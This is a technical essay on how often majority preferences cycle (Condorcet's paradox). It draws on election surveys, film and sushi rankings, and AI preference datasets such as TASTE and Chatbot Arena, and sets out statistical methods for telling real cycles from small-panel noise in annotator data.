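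The main evidence on the other side comes from Boehmer and Schaar's *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2023). Most of the "voters" in their 7,582 elections are things such as weeks in a boxing ranking, stages of the Tour de France and statistical indicators of the quality of life in different cities, rather than people. To compare the datasets, they generated 500 elections from each by drawing 15 candidates at random and then drawing 30 votes, with repeats allowed.

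| | Condorcet winner | Unbeaten candidate, but with a tie | Every candidate loses to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated elections | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| City rankings | 37% | 28% | 35% |

Ties therefore account for 8 of the 14 percentage points by which the whole collection falls short, and 28 of the 63 points for cities. Every case in the last column has a cycle, because without one at least one candidate is always unbeaten. The middle column may also include cases with cycles among the candidates below the unbeaten one.

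The high number of ties follows from the design. With 30 voters, two alternatives tie about 14% of the time if each voter is equally likely to prefer either one. Caizergues and colleagues note that the chance of a tie goes to zero as the electorate grows.

The 35% for cities is a real failure of majority rule, but a narrow one, because all 500 city elections come from a single table that ranks 216 cities on 12 indicators. A city that does well on one indicator may not do well on another, so the rankings behave much like random votes. For 15 candidates and many random voters, May's formula gives a 39% chance of a Condorcet winner, close to the 37% that Boehmer and Schaar found. Datasets with very similar votes, such as successive weeks of the same sports ranking, have a Condorcet winner about 96% of the time.

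### Why majorities rarely cycle

The best-known explanation is that voters' preferences are single-peaked, a condition the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. The usual example is a left-right scale. With a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing party, supporters of the left rank the right last, supporters of the right rank the left last, and centrists can rank either last, so nobody ranks the centre last.

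A majority cycle among three options cannot occur if there is one option that no voter ranks last. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The voters who prefer C to A and the voters who prefer A to B each make up more than half of the total, so some voters are in both groups and rank the options C, A, B. By the same argument, some voters must rank them A, B, C and others B, C, A. Each option is last in one of these three rankings, so the cycle requires every option to be ranked last by someone. The same is true of the reverse cycle.

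Amartya Sen generalised the condition in 1966. In the three rotating rankings, each option appears once in first place, once in the middle and once last. A cycle is therefore impossible if at least one option is never first, never in the middle or never last. Sen called preferences value-restricted if every set of three options contains such an option. Single-peaked preferences are the case where some option in each set is never last.

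Real electorates almost never meet these conditions exactly, because a single dissenting voter can break them. Mattei and colleagues found single-peaked preferences in fewer than 0.05% of their three-film elections, yet cycles were still rare. (They describe Sen's middle condition as requiring an option that voters always put in the middle. Sen's actual condition requires an option that voters never put there, so their count of zero does not test it.) Boehmer and Schaar cite an analysis of two sets of ballots from Ireland's 2002 general election, each with more than 10,000 votes. Making either set single-peaked would require discarding over 95% of the voters.

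The evidence better fits a weaker condition, that the middle option is seldom ranked last. Suppose B is the middle option. If 55% prefer C to A and 55% prefer A to B, the two groups add up to 110% of the voters, so by the overlap argument at least 10% must rank C, A, B. If only 4% put B last, at least one of these two majorities must be 52% or smaller. A cycle can therefore occur when very few people rank the middle option last, but at least one of its margins must be narrow. The narrow margins in Minneapolis and Oakland are what we would expect if such voters are uncommon.

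Barbaro and Kurella describe the weaker condition slightly differently, as the middle option being ranked last less often than the other two. That alone does not rule out a cycle. In the earlier example with camps of 45%, 30% and 25%, only 25% of voters rank B last, fewer than rank A or C last, but the majorities still form a cycle.

There is evidence that ideology structures the rankings. In a regression on 1.76 million party ratings, the ideological distance between respondent and party strongly predicted the rating. Distance itself accounted for about 51% of the variation. The full model accounted for 83%, but this includes differences between respondents and between elections in how high the ratings were overall. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government likewise considers cycles a small risk in partisan elections, where voters' preferences largely follow a left-right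 scale.

But a single scale doesn't fully explain this. Barbaro and Kurella found that three underlying factors were enough to describe the ratings in 49% of elections, and two were enough in another 34%. In spatial voting theory, Charles Plott showed in 1967 that with more than one dimension, a Condorcet winner requires voters to be arranged around it with a symmetry that a large electorate will hardly ever have. However, Plott's result concerns a choice among all possible positions, and these voters were choosing among at most nine parties. A party can easily beat each of eight rivals by a majority even if some hypothetical party would have beaten it.

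The film and music ratings suggest another protection against cycles. Mattei and colleagues think people judge films for many different reasons, so a left-right scale is very unlikely to be what prevents them. A more likely cause is that some films are more popular than others. If most people's rankings lean towards the same order, as in the Mallows model, the majorities will follow that order even when individual rankings vary widely.

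### The Dutch election of 2017

The closest three-way contest in Barbaro and Kurella's data shows how these protections work when margins are small. From left to right, the parties were GroenLinks (GL), the centrist D66 and the conservative VVD. Among 938 respondents, D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GL by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GL, which made it the Condorcet winner.

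Random variation in a sample of this size typically shifts each of the first two margins by about 26 or 27 votes, so either could easily have gone the other way. If both had, while D66 still beat GL, there would have been a cycle. It is harder for both to reverse together, because an additional respondent who ranks the VVD last helps GL overtake the VVD but also strengthens D66's lead over the VVD. A respondent who ranks the VVD first does the opposite. Only people with the ranking GL, VVD, D66, one of the two that put the centrist D66 last, push both results towards a cycle, and just 50 respondents, about 5%, held it.

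Barbaro and Kurella illustrate this by imagining 16 additional respondents. All 16 would need to hold that one ranking to reverse both margins, and the chance of that is practically zero. The mechanism still holds, but the illustration understates how much a bootstrap sample can vary, because the bootstrap redraws all 938 respondents, not just 16.

Their illustration also leaves out a shorter route to a cycle. If GL had overtaken D66 and the other two results had stayed the same, the cycle would have run in the opposite direction. D66's position in the centre makes this cycle less likely too. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties, and fewer than 20% ranked D66 last. Most voters who prefer GL to D66 also prefer GL to the VVD, so a sample with enough of them to put GL ahead of D66 would probably also wipe out the VVD's 8-vote lead over GL, making GL the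 Condorcet winner. The narrow margins therefore made it uncertain which party won, but did not make a cycle likely.

### Which cases resemble people judging AI responses

The most relevant evidence depends on whether one wants to predict the majorities of a small panel or of the population behind it. For a panel of three to ten annotators, the online polls are closest in size, and they suggest that ties and cycles will be common in the raw data. For the population, the film and music ratings are probably the best guide. Like AI responses, films differ both in quality and in whom they appeal to, and people can judge them without reference to politics. The surveys and public elections are further evidence that large groups can disagree strongly and still have consistent majorities.

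None of these datasets closely resembles preference data for AI training. Netflix users had usually chosen the films they rated, while annotators judge whatever responses the developer assigns. Annotators also work from written guidelines, which should make their rankings more alike and cycles rarer. On the other hand, when a small panel compares responses two at a time, inconsistent individuals can cause cycles that ratings and ranked ballots rule out.

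A more serious difference could be the number of dimensions on which responses vary. Suppose an accurate but long-winded response A, a brief but cold response B and a friendly but unreliable response C compare as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

If a third of annotators care only about accuracy, a third only about brevity and a third only about warmth, the majorities form a cycle with margins of 1/3. The city rankings are similar, because each "voter" in them is a single criterion. But real annotators usually weigh several criteria at once, as do people who rate films or parties. Cycles are rare in the film and party ratings, so having many dimensions is not enough to produce cycles.

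The lack of a shared scale matters more for some prompts than for others. Responses to a question about immigration might run from left to right, with a balanced answer that few annotators would rank last. Three poems about autumn have no such order, but if one is clearly better, most annotators will rank it first and there will be no cycle. If all three are equally good, neither a shared scale nor agreement on quality prevents a cycle, and whether one appears depends on how the annotators' tastes are distributed.

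Near-duplicates are another feature that elections seldom have. A developer who samples several responses from one model may get two that differ by only a few words. If A and A′ are nearly identical and B is different, annotators will usually rank both above B or both below it. B is then almost never ranked in the middle, which nearly satisfies one of Sen's conditions, so a cycle is unlikely even though A and A′ are almost tied. Three near-duplicates need not meet any such condition. If annotators see no real difference between them and rank them at random, a panel of three will produce cycles at the impartial-culture rate of 5.6%. A dataset with many such triads could contain a substantial number of cycles, nearly all of them among responses that users would find equally good.

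## What AI preference datasets show

Most AI preference datasets cannot show whether majorities cycle. Some, such as HelpSteer3, have only two responses per prompt, and others have too few annotators per prompt. Zhang and colleagues list one annotator per prompt for PRISM and for HH, Anthropic's early collection of 169,352 comparisons. One annotator can choose inconsistently, but a majority cycle requires several annotators.

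*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in data on AI-generated images. The training data for HPSv2, a model that predicts which image people will prefer, have one annotator per comparison.

A few datasets come closer. In TASTE itself, five designers rank the same four images for each prompt, which gives a majority on every pair. In a small test portion of HPSv2, the same ten annotators judged nine AI-generated images for each of 400 prompts. Nine images form 84 triads per prompt, but with ten annotators the vote on a pair can tie. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has many annotators on some prompts but records only each annotator's favourite.

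### Designers ranking AI-generated images

TASTE comes closest to a direct measurement of cycles. Zhu and colleagues gave design briefs for posters, logos, social media posts and similar work to four image generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. They hired five professional designers to judge the images' aesthetics and another five to judge how well the images matched a written description. The designers read each brief and chose between two images at a time, without knowing which generator had made which. They judged each set of four images on only one of nine criteria, with 80 prompts per criterion.

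Zhu and colleagues turned each designer's choices into a ranking and found no cycles within any of the 3,600 sets of choices, which is surprising. The designers kept choosing until they had a settled ranking, so the interface may have inferred some comparisons from earlier ones instead of asking for all six. Either way, every majority cycle in the results comes from disagreement between consistent rankings.

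The cycle rate in TASTE is the share of prompts with at least one cyclic triad among the four images. It ranges from 6.2% to 15.0% across the nine criteria, compared with 21.1% for five random raters. The table also shows how often two designers in a cohort ordered a pair of images the same way, calculated from the rank correlations in the paper:

| Criterion | Cohort | Agreement between two designers | Prompts with a cycle, out of 80 |
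|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Aesthetics | 58% | 12 |
| Mood and tone | Aesthetics | 57% | 10 |
| Visual hierarchy | Aesthetics | 56% | 7 |
| Colour harmony | Aesthetics | 55% | 11 |
| Typography (craft) | Aesthetics | 56% | 6 |
| Overall preference | Descriptions | 58% | 12 |
| Colour accuracy | Descriptions | 57% | 9 |
| Spatial accuracy | Descriptions | 59% | 12 |
| Typography (correct text) | Descriptions | 61% | 5 |

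In total, 84 of the 720 prompts (11.7%) have a cycle. Random raters would have produced about 152, so the designers' majorities were clearly more orderly than chance. The evidence for any single criterion is weaker because each has just 80 prompts, and only four of the nine rates are significantly below the random rate.

The differences between the criteria may be due to chance. If all nine had the same true cycle rate, a spread at least this wide would still occur about half the time. Criteria with more agreement also don't consistently have fewer cycles. Spatial accuracy, for example, has the second-highest agreement but ties for the most cycles.

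The two overall-preference criteria have a combined rate of 15.0%, compared with 10.7% for the seven narrower ones. This gap could also be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction, because designers giving an overall verdict can disagree about how much typography matters, which doesn't arise when they judge typography alone. Training data for language models usually record overall verdicts, so 15.0% is probably the more relevant figure. It is based on only 160 prompts, so the plausible range is about 10% to 21%, and the top of that range is close to the random rate.

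Some prompts with a cycle still have a Condorcet winner. With five random raters, 21.1% of prompts with four responses have a cycle, but only 13.9% have no winner. If the same ratio held in TASTE, about 8% of its prompts would have no winner. A prompt with a cycle has one or two cyclic triads out of four, so between 2.9% and 5.8% of all triads in TASTE are cyclic, compared with 6.9% for random raters.

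Every cycle in TASTE is also fragile, because at least two of its three contests were decided by a single vote. By the same counting as for panels of three and four, five consistent annotators can agree with a cycle at most ten times in total, and its three majorities need at least nine agreements. The votes must therefore be 3–2 in all three contests, or 4–1 in one and 3–2 in the other two.

Such narrow results are common throughout the dataset. The designers split 3–2 on 46.6% of pairs, compared with 62.5% for random raters. Zhu and colleagues list 62.5% as the average size of a majority among random raters, but that average is 68.75%. The designers' average majorities, between 72% and 77%, are therefore closer to random than they appear in the paper's table. Zhu and colleagues also interpret the low cycle rates as evidence that the designers do not divide into factions, but this is an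 inference beyond the cycle count itself.

### Sushi, films and photo-style images

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues measured cycles in three older datasets, again with four items and five people. The first was a set of about 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, from which they drew people and items at random. The second was ratings of the 100 most-rated films in MovieLens, a recommendation dataset. The third was the HPSv2 test data for photo-style images, limited to the four strongest of the nine image generators.

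| Data | Agreement between two people | Sets with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Random raters | 50% | 21.1% |
| Films | 61% | 14.6% |
| TASTE, all criteria | 58% | 11.7% |
| Sushi | 57% | 10.7% |
| Photo-style images | 65% | 6.0% |

It seems odd that the film rankings produced more cycles than the sushi rankings, since people agreed more about films. This may be partly because the film data are ratings from one to five. If someone rated four films at random on that scale, all four ratings would differ only 19% of the time. Many of the film rankings must therefore contain ties, and any method of breaking them adds some arbitrary order. Average agreement also doesn't show how closely matched the films in each set are.

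The more important comparison is with the Netflix elections of Mattei and colleagues, where cycles among four films were very rare. Those elections had far more voters and no tied ratings, so the two studies differ in more than size. But opinions about films are very unlikely to be so much more cyclic in one dataset than in the other, so most of the 14.6% is probably noise from using only five people at a time. Some of the TASTE rate must be noise for the same reason, and estimating how much requires a correction for panel size.

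The image figure is less precise than 20,000 independent samples would make it, because the samples are repeated draws of five annotators from the same ten people on the same 400 prompts. Including the five weaker generators would probably have reduced the share of cyclic triads, since an image that nearly everyone ranks last cannot be part of a cycle.

The InstructGPT annotators made the same choice 72.6% of the time, more often than people did in any of these datasets. A panel of five such annotators would probably produce fewer cycles than the designers did, but the sushi and film results show that the agreement rate alone does not determine the cycle rate.

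### Community Alignment and the missing comparisons

Community Alignment, a dataset of text responses, resembles chatbot training data more closely than TASTE does. Its 3,603 annotators are in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same four responses on 2,582 prompts, but Zhang and colleagues collected only their first choices, which limits the dataset's use for counting cycles.

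Annotators' first choices can establish a Condorcet winner but never a cycle. If more than half of the annotators choose A, then more than half prefer A to each alternative. An annotator who chooses C reveals nothing about A against B, so a majority for A over B is certain only if more than half of all annotators chose A. Establishing a cycle of A, B and C would therefore require each of the three to be the first choice of more than half, which is impossible.

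Suppose four of ten annotators choose A, three choose B, three choose C, and everyone would rank D last. Two of the many possibilities for the other places are:

| First choice | Annotators | Rankings that give a cycle | Rankings that give no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| B | 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| C | 3 | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The two sets of rankings would produce identical recorded data, but only the first contains a majority cycle. In the first set, A beats B by 7–3, B beats C by 7–3, and C beats A by 6–4. In the second, B beats A by 6–4 and C by 7–3, so B is the Condorcet winner.

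To train a model on annotators' favourite responses, developers often convert each choice into three pairs, matching the chosen response with each rejected one. Counting majorities in those pairs can be misleading because it always gives a cycle rate of zero, whatever the annotators think. In the converted data, A beats B if more people chose A than B, so the responses are ranked by their number of first choices. Fitting a Luce model to the choices fills in the missing preferences but assumes that the population has no cycles. Any cycle rate for Community Alignment therefore depends on a guess about how the annotators would have ranked the responses they rejected.

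The dataset is more informative about how the choice of responses affects disagreement. Developers usually sample each response to a prompt independently, and Zhang and colleagues found that this produces similar answers. They classified responses as expressing traditional or secular values, and as emphasising security or self-expression. On average, only 15% of independently sampled sets of four contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method for three of the four opening responses in Community Alignment and added an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model as the fourth.

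A cycle rate thus depends on both how a developer generated the responses and who judged them. When the responses are similar, a real cycle can go undetected, because people who disagree about religion or security never compare responses that differ on those subjects.

### Cycles among whole models

Some of the cycles reported in AI preference data are among models rather than responses. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They added up the wins and losses of each of 20 models against every other model. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM beat GPT4All by 2, and GPT4All beat RWKV by 2.

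Two-vote margins are very weak evidence of a cycle. If users have no preference between two models, the margin typically varies by the square root of the number of votes, so a margin of two is unremarkable for any pair with more than four votes.

The win counts and margins that Lanctot and colleagues published imply that four of the 1,140 triads of models (0.35%) are cyclic. All four include ChatGLM's win over GPT4All, and a single changed vote would have made that win a tie and removed all four cycles. The cycles are far from the top of the ranking, where GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner because it beat all 19 other models.

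*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven sets of model comparisons, covering text, images, video, visual questions and web search. Every set had a Condorcet winner, but four also had a cycle among the models below it. One of the four was the early Chatbot Arena data, where the cycle contained the same three models. In another, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on visual questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three.

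Gharat and colleagues conclude that violations of transitivity are common in real preference data. These violations can be small. Three of the eight image generators in their data form a cycle with majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%, and reliably distinguishing 51% from an even split takes nearly 10,000 votes on that pair. The Condorcet winner gets at least 60% against every rival.

The seven Condorcet winners were also compared only with the other models that Gharat and colleagues selected. In four of the sets, they kept only models with publicly available prices, which left five models in the text comparison. In the other three, they kept a group of models in which every pair had at least one vote. Either rule could have removed a model that would have beaten the winner.

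Even a well-supported cycle among models would not imply a cycle among responses to any prompt. Suppose three models each answer equal numbers of coding, poetry and translation prompts, and all users agree on how good the answers are:

| Prompts | Every user's ranking of the models' answers |
|---|---|
| Coding | A, B, C |
| Poetry | B, C, A |
| Translation | C, A, B |

Model A beats B on two-thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. The models form a cycle even though no two users disagree. A reward model could match every preference, because it scores each response to its own prompt and can score a model differently on different prompts. The cycle would be a problem for a leaderboard, which gives each model one score.

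Pooling over prompts can also hide cycles. If majorities prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A on half of the prompts, and have the opposite preferences by equal margins on the other half, every pair of models ties overall. In Chatbot Arena, the votes on A against B come from different users and prompts than the votes on B against C. A difference between those users or prompts could create a cycle even if no fixed group of people judging a fixed set of prompts would produce one.

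### Cycles in the choices of one AI judge

Developers often have a language model compare responses in place of human annotators. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max as a judge of answers that different models gave to the same questions, and reported a non-transitivity rate of 67.96%. This is the share of answers that belong to a group in which a chain of preferences leads from any answer to any other, not the share of triads that are cyclic. Yu and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. If the judge's verdict changed with the order, they counted the pair as a tie and let the chain run through it in either direction.

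This measure can be very high even when cycles are rare. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently from first to seventh, except that it prefers the seventh to the first. Five of the 35 triads (14%) are cyclic, but all seven answers count as non-transitive. If the judge's verdict on the first and seventh answers instead depends on the order in which they are presented, the pair is a tie and no triad is cyclic, but all seven answers still count as non-transitive.

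*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes an explanation for such inconsistencies that resembles Condorcet's paradox. The researchers asked seven language models to compare 50 items in each of four categories: jokes, people in a moral dilemma, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They presented each pair repeatedly, with four different wordings and in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of several orderings of the items, drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Each ordering is consistent, but a mixture of them can produce a cycle, just as pooling the answers of consistent annotators can. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering.

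The comparison with a divided population has limits, because some of the largest mixtures appeared in the factual tasks. It took the equivalent of almost five orderings to account for the answers that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave about which city had more people. Those orderings can hardly represent different values, and they may reflect different mistakes.

The test that Chawla and colleagues used to reject a single ordering detects more than cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the test requires it to choose A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 60% would count as a violation, although A, B and C would not form a cycle.

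These rates measure how inconsistent a single AI judge is, like an annotator whose own choices conflict. They don't measure disagreement between annotators, so they don't estimate how often human majorities cycle. The judge could have many cycles when human majorities had none, or the reverse. A developer who trains a reward model on the judge's choices still needs to know about its cycles, because a model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce them.

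AI judges also cannot reliably fill in comparisons that a human dataset lacks. Zhu and colleagues tested six general-purpose models and three specialised image scorers on TASTE. The nine systems matched the designers' majority on 49.9% to 54.3% of pairs, when guessing would match 50%. The six general-purpose models often chose by position. When the researchers swapped the two images, these models still picked the same side on 44% to 87% of pairs. The largest of them had about 33 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems may do better. But if judges like these filled in the missing comparisons, any cycles in the completed data could come from the order of the images.

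## Testing a dataset for cycles and estimating the true rate

A developer will usually have to collect new judgments to measure how often majorities cycle. A few hundred prompts may be enough, but each needs many annotators. The main difficulty is separating cycles that exist in the population from those that small panels produce by chance.

### Choosing prompts, responses and annotators

The prompts should be ones on which people want different things, such as requests for personal advice, political questions and creative writing, because a response that more than half of annotators rank first cannot be part of a cycle. A small pilot panel can find contested prompts, but a different panel should measure the cycle rate. The pilot panel's close votes will be close partly by chance, and a second panel's votes on the same prompts will tend to be more lopsided. The measured rate will apply only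 to contested prompts, so a developer who wants the rate for ordinary use also needs a random sample of prompts.

Each prompt needs at least three responses, which take an annotator three comparisons and give one triad. Four responses are more efficient because six comparisons give four triads. The responses should differ in ways users would notice, so it may help to have a model write a varied set together, as Zhang and colleagues did.

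The same annotators should judge every pair of responses to a prompt. Each annotator's consistency prevents many chance cycles, and that protection disappears when different people judge each pair. The table shows how much this matters when annotators have no shared preferences and each pair gets five votes:

| Who judges the pairs | Cyclic triads | Four-response prompts with a cycle | Four-response prompts with no Condorcet winner |
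|---|---|---|---|
| The same five people judge all of them | 6.9% | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| A different five people judge each one | 25% | 62.5% | 50% |

Earlier judgments can also influence later ones. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) reports an experiment in which Finnish participants evaluated policy ideas. Of the ratings that followed a one-star rating, 41% were also one star, compared with 22% of those that followed a five-star rating. Part of this difference may arise because some raters are consistently harsh. Showing each annotator the pairs in a different random order keeps any influence from earlier judgments from favouring the same response every time.

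The Finnish experiment also suggests a way to save money. When participants ranked several ideas at once, they spent less time per comparison, which could potentially cut the total time by two-thirds. But rankings don't reveal inconsistency in an annotator's own choices. A developer could collect rankings for most prompts and separate pairwise choices for the rest, to check how often individuals contradict themselves.

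### Counting cycles and ties

The next step is to compute the majority margin for every pair, then count the cyclic triads and, separately, the prompts without a Condorcet winner. If the annotators gave full rankings, there is a shortcut for a single triad. List states the rule and credits it to Nicholas Miller. Each ranking cancels against its exact reverse, because two people with opposite rankings have no net effect on any pair. Take 100 annotators who divide as follows:

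| Ranking | Annotators | Reverse ranking | Annotators | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | C, B, A | 14 | 16 for A, B, C |
| B, C, A | 20 | A, C, B | 12 | 8 for B, C, A |
| C, A, B | 15 | B, A, C | 9 | 6 for C, A, B |

The majorities form a cycle if and only if the three rankings left over all come from the same column and each accounts for less than half of the remaining annotators. Here 16 of the 30 remaining annotators hold the ranking A, B, C, so there is no cycle. If two of them switched to C, A, B, the remainders would be 14, 8 and 8, and there would be a cycle.

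Ties need their own category. An odd number of annotators prevents them, unless annotators may call two responses equal. With ten annotators and an evenly divided population, about a quarter of pairs tie. Breaking ties at random is risky because, if all three pairs in a triad are tied, three coin tosses produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

More elaborate methods of breaking ties can distort the count too. Barbaro and Kurella randomly raised or lowered every rating on their 11-point scale by up to 1.1 points. This removes ties, but it can reverse the order of two parties that a respondent rated one or two points apart. In four elections, more than 5% of the altered datasets had a cycle.

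Some published counts of cycles include ties. Regenwetter and colleagues use "cyclical" and "intransitive" interchangeably, so their counts include samples in which A beats B, B beats C, and A and C tie. Such a triad has no cycle, because A is unbeaten.

### How often a small panel gets the majority wrong

In close contests, a panel's majority often differs from the population's. The table gives the chance of a reversal for randomly drawn annotators:

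| Majority in the population | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 48% | 47% | 42% |
| 55–45 | 41% | 37% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| 70–30 | 16% | 8% | under 0.01% |

Most reversals produce a wrong ranking rather than a cycle. Suppose the population's majorities rank the responses A, B, C. A panel can get one or more of the three pairs wrong in seven ways, and five of these put the responses in a different order. The other two produce cycles. In one, the panel reverses only A against C, which is often the most lopsided contest. In the other, it reverses A against B and B against C but gets A against C right.

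Regenwetter and colleagues measured both kinds of error by drawing 10,000 samples of each size from real election surveys. In the 1996 US survey, the majorities ranked Clinton first, Dole second and Perot third. Only 29% of five-person samples reproduced that ranking, but just 3% were intransitive. Of the 50-person samples, 80% reproduced the ranking and none were intransitive.

In the German survey of 1976, the closest contest had a margin of about two percentage points. Cycles had disappeared in samples of 2,000 people, but these samples still picked the wrong winner about 19% of the time. A developer may therefore need far fewer annotators to learn that a prompt has no cycle than to learn which response the majority favours.

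Very small panels cannot establish that a particular prompt has a cycle in the population, because each of the three majorities must be too large to attribute to chance. In a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, five annotators would have to be unanimous on all three pairs. That would take 15 agreements with the cycle, but a consistent annotator can agree with it on at most two pairs, so five can supply at most ten. The smallest panel that can pass the test has 30 people, and it passes only if they split into three equal groups, so that every vote is 20 to 10. With 101 annotators, each majority must be at least 60 to 41. Smaller panels are still useful for estimating the rate of cycles across many prompts.

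### Separating chance cycles from real ones

The easiest check is to compare the number of cycles with what random ranking would produce, given the same panel size, number of responses and assignment of annotators to pairs. Zhu and colleagues did this for the designers in TASTE. For each criterion, random ranking would have produced a cycle in about 17 of the 80 prompts, and a count of nine or fewer was significantly lower. A count that low shows only that people are not ranking at random. The remaining cycles could be real or due to chance.

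A bootstrap over annotators, like the one Barbaro and Kurella ran on survey respondents, shows roughly how much the result depends on who was on the panel. Each person's choices must stay together, because one unusual annotator can affect the whole dataset. In one of the two groups of designers in TASTE, the same person was in the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria. Resampling individual votes would treat that person's choices as if they came from many different people. A developer who wants a rate for prompts in general should resample the prompts as well.

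Suppose 101 annotators split into camps of 45, 31 and 25 with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle, and the narrowest is 56 to 45. About 86% of bootstrap samples would repeat the cycle, which falls short of the usual 95% standard. With five annotators, the bootstrap is nearly useless, because only about 4% of the resampled panels would contain all five people and none could include a ranking that none of the five held.

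The best test is to track the cycle rate as the panel grows. Chance cycles disappear in large panels and real ones remain, so across a whole dataset without exact ties, the rate should settle at the share of triads that are cyclic in the population, or fall to zero if none are.

Two invented populations show how large the panels may need to be. Both contain only the three rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In the transitive population, the shares are 55%, 25% and 20%, so the majorities follow the largest camp. In the cyclic population, they are 45%, 30% and 25%. A panel drawn from either one has a cycle exactly when no camp holds more than half of its seats, so the binomial distribution gives the chances:

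| Annotators in the panel | Chance of a cycle, transitive population | Chance of a cycle, cyclic population |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 33% |
| 11 | 32% | 52% |
| 51 | 24% | 76% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 501 | 1% | 99% |

With five annotators, the two populations look similar. Comparing panels of five with panels of 11 doesn't distinguish them either, because the cycle rate rises from five to 11 in both populations. The difference becomes clear only at around 50 annotators, and even at 101 the transitive population produces a cycle in about one panel in six.

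This transitive population is unusually hard because everyone in it holds one of the three rankings that make up a cycle. In the 1996 US survey, the rate had already fallen to zero at 50 people. But no fixed panel size is safe for every population, as Tsetlin and colleagues' example showed, where one camp made up just over half the population.

To test panels of different sizes, a developer can recruit one large panel and repeatedly draw smaller ones from it, as Regenwetter and colleagues did with survey respondents. Triads in which one pair splits as closely as 51–49 will remain undecided at any affordable panel size, so the developer should report them separately rather than as cycles or rankings.

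### Common errors in reporting a cycle rate

A cycle rate per prompt should be compared with a random baseline per prompt. In TASTE, 11.7% of prompts had a cycle, a little over half the 21.1% expected by chance. It is easy to compare the 11.7% with 8.8%, the best-known random figure for triads, and wrongly conclude that the designers were more cyclic than chance. The four triads from one prompt also share pairs, so a calculation of statistical uncertainty should not treat them as four independent observations.

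Near-duplicate responses inflate the measured cycle rate in a less obvious way. Suppose half of the triads in a dataset consist of three nearly identical responses that annotators rank at random, and the other half never produce a cycle. With panels of five, about 3.5% of all triads will appear cyclic. Larger panels don't correct this, because the population has no majority preference between near-duplicates. As panels grow, the rate for the whole dataset rises towards 4.4%, which looks like a real cycle rate settling at a positive value. Near-duplicates therefore have to be removed before the test with larger panels. Asking a few annotators whether they see any meaningful difference between two responses is probably the simplest way to find them.

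### An estimate for prompts with diverse annotators

Estimating the population cycle rate for language model responses requires combining results from large groups judging other things with results from small panels judging AI output. The table gives approximate rates per triad. Rates for the four-item sets judged by five people are based on the assumption that sets with a cycle contain as many cyclic triads, on average, as such sets would if people ranked the items at random.

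| What people judged | People per set | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and candidates in national surveys | about 1,700 | 0.06% |
| Netflix films | at least 350 | under 0.3% |
| Candidates in ranked-ballot elections | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| AI images, photo-style | 5 | 2.0% |
| Sushi | 5 | 3.5% |
| AI images, graphic design (TASTE) | 5 | 3.8% |
| Random rankings | 5 | 6.9% |

The figure for ranked-ballot elections comes from 883 three-candidate contests that researchers extracted from 84 elections of the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation. In the Finnish experiment, which covered policy ideas, 38 of the 41 topics had a Condorcet winner. With so few topics, the true share without a winner could be from about 2% to 20%, and some of the three exceptions may have been ties rather than cycles.

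The large-group rates are close to population rates, but for different kinds of choices. The panel rates come from more relevant choices but include a lot of noise. To correct the TASTE figure, let N be the rate at which a panel of five shows a cycle when the population has none, and C the rate when the population does have one. If a fraction f of triads are cyclic in the population, the observed rate R is

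R = (1 − f) · N + f · C, so f = (R − N) / (C − N)

The Mallows model gives an N of about 3%, which is how often a panel of five will have a cycle if its voters agree with one another on about 58% of pairs, as the designers did. The 45/30/25 population above gives a C of 33%. With these values, the formula implies that about 2.7% of triads in the population are cyclic, though sampling error in R alone would allow anything from zero to about 5%.

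The estimated rate of population cycles depends heavily on both assumptions. The estimate of N assumes that all prompts are equally contentious. If designers had no shared preference on 60% of prompts and agreed 70% of the time on the rest, their average agreement would still be 58%, but chance alone would produce a cycle in about 4.4% of triads. That is more than the 3.8% in the data, so TASTE is compatible with no population cycles. The estimate of C assumes strong cycles. If cyclic populations had narrower margins and showed a cycle in only 10% of panels, the same data would imply that about 11% of triads are cyclic. TASTE therefore doesn't usefully limit the true rate in either direction.

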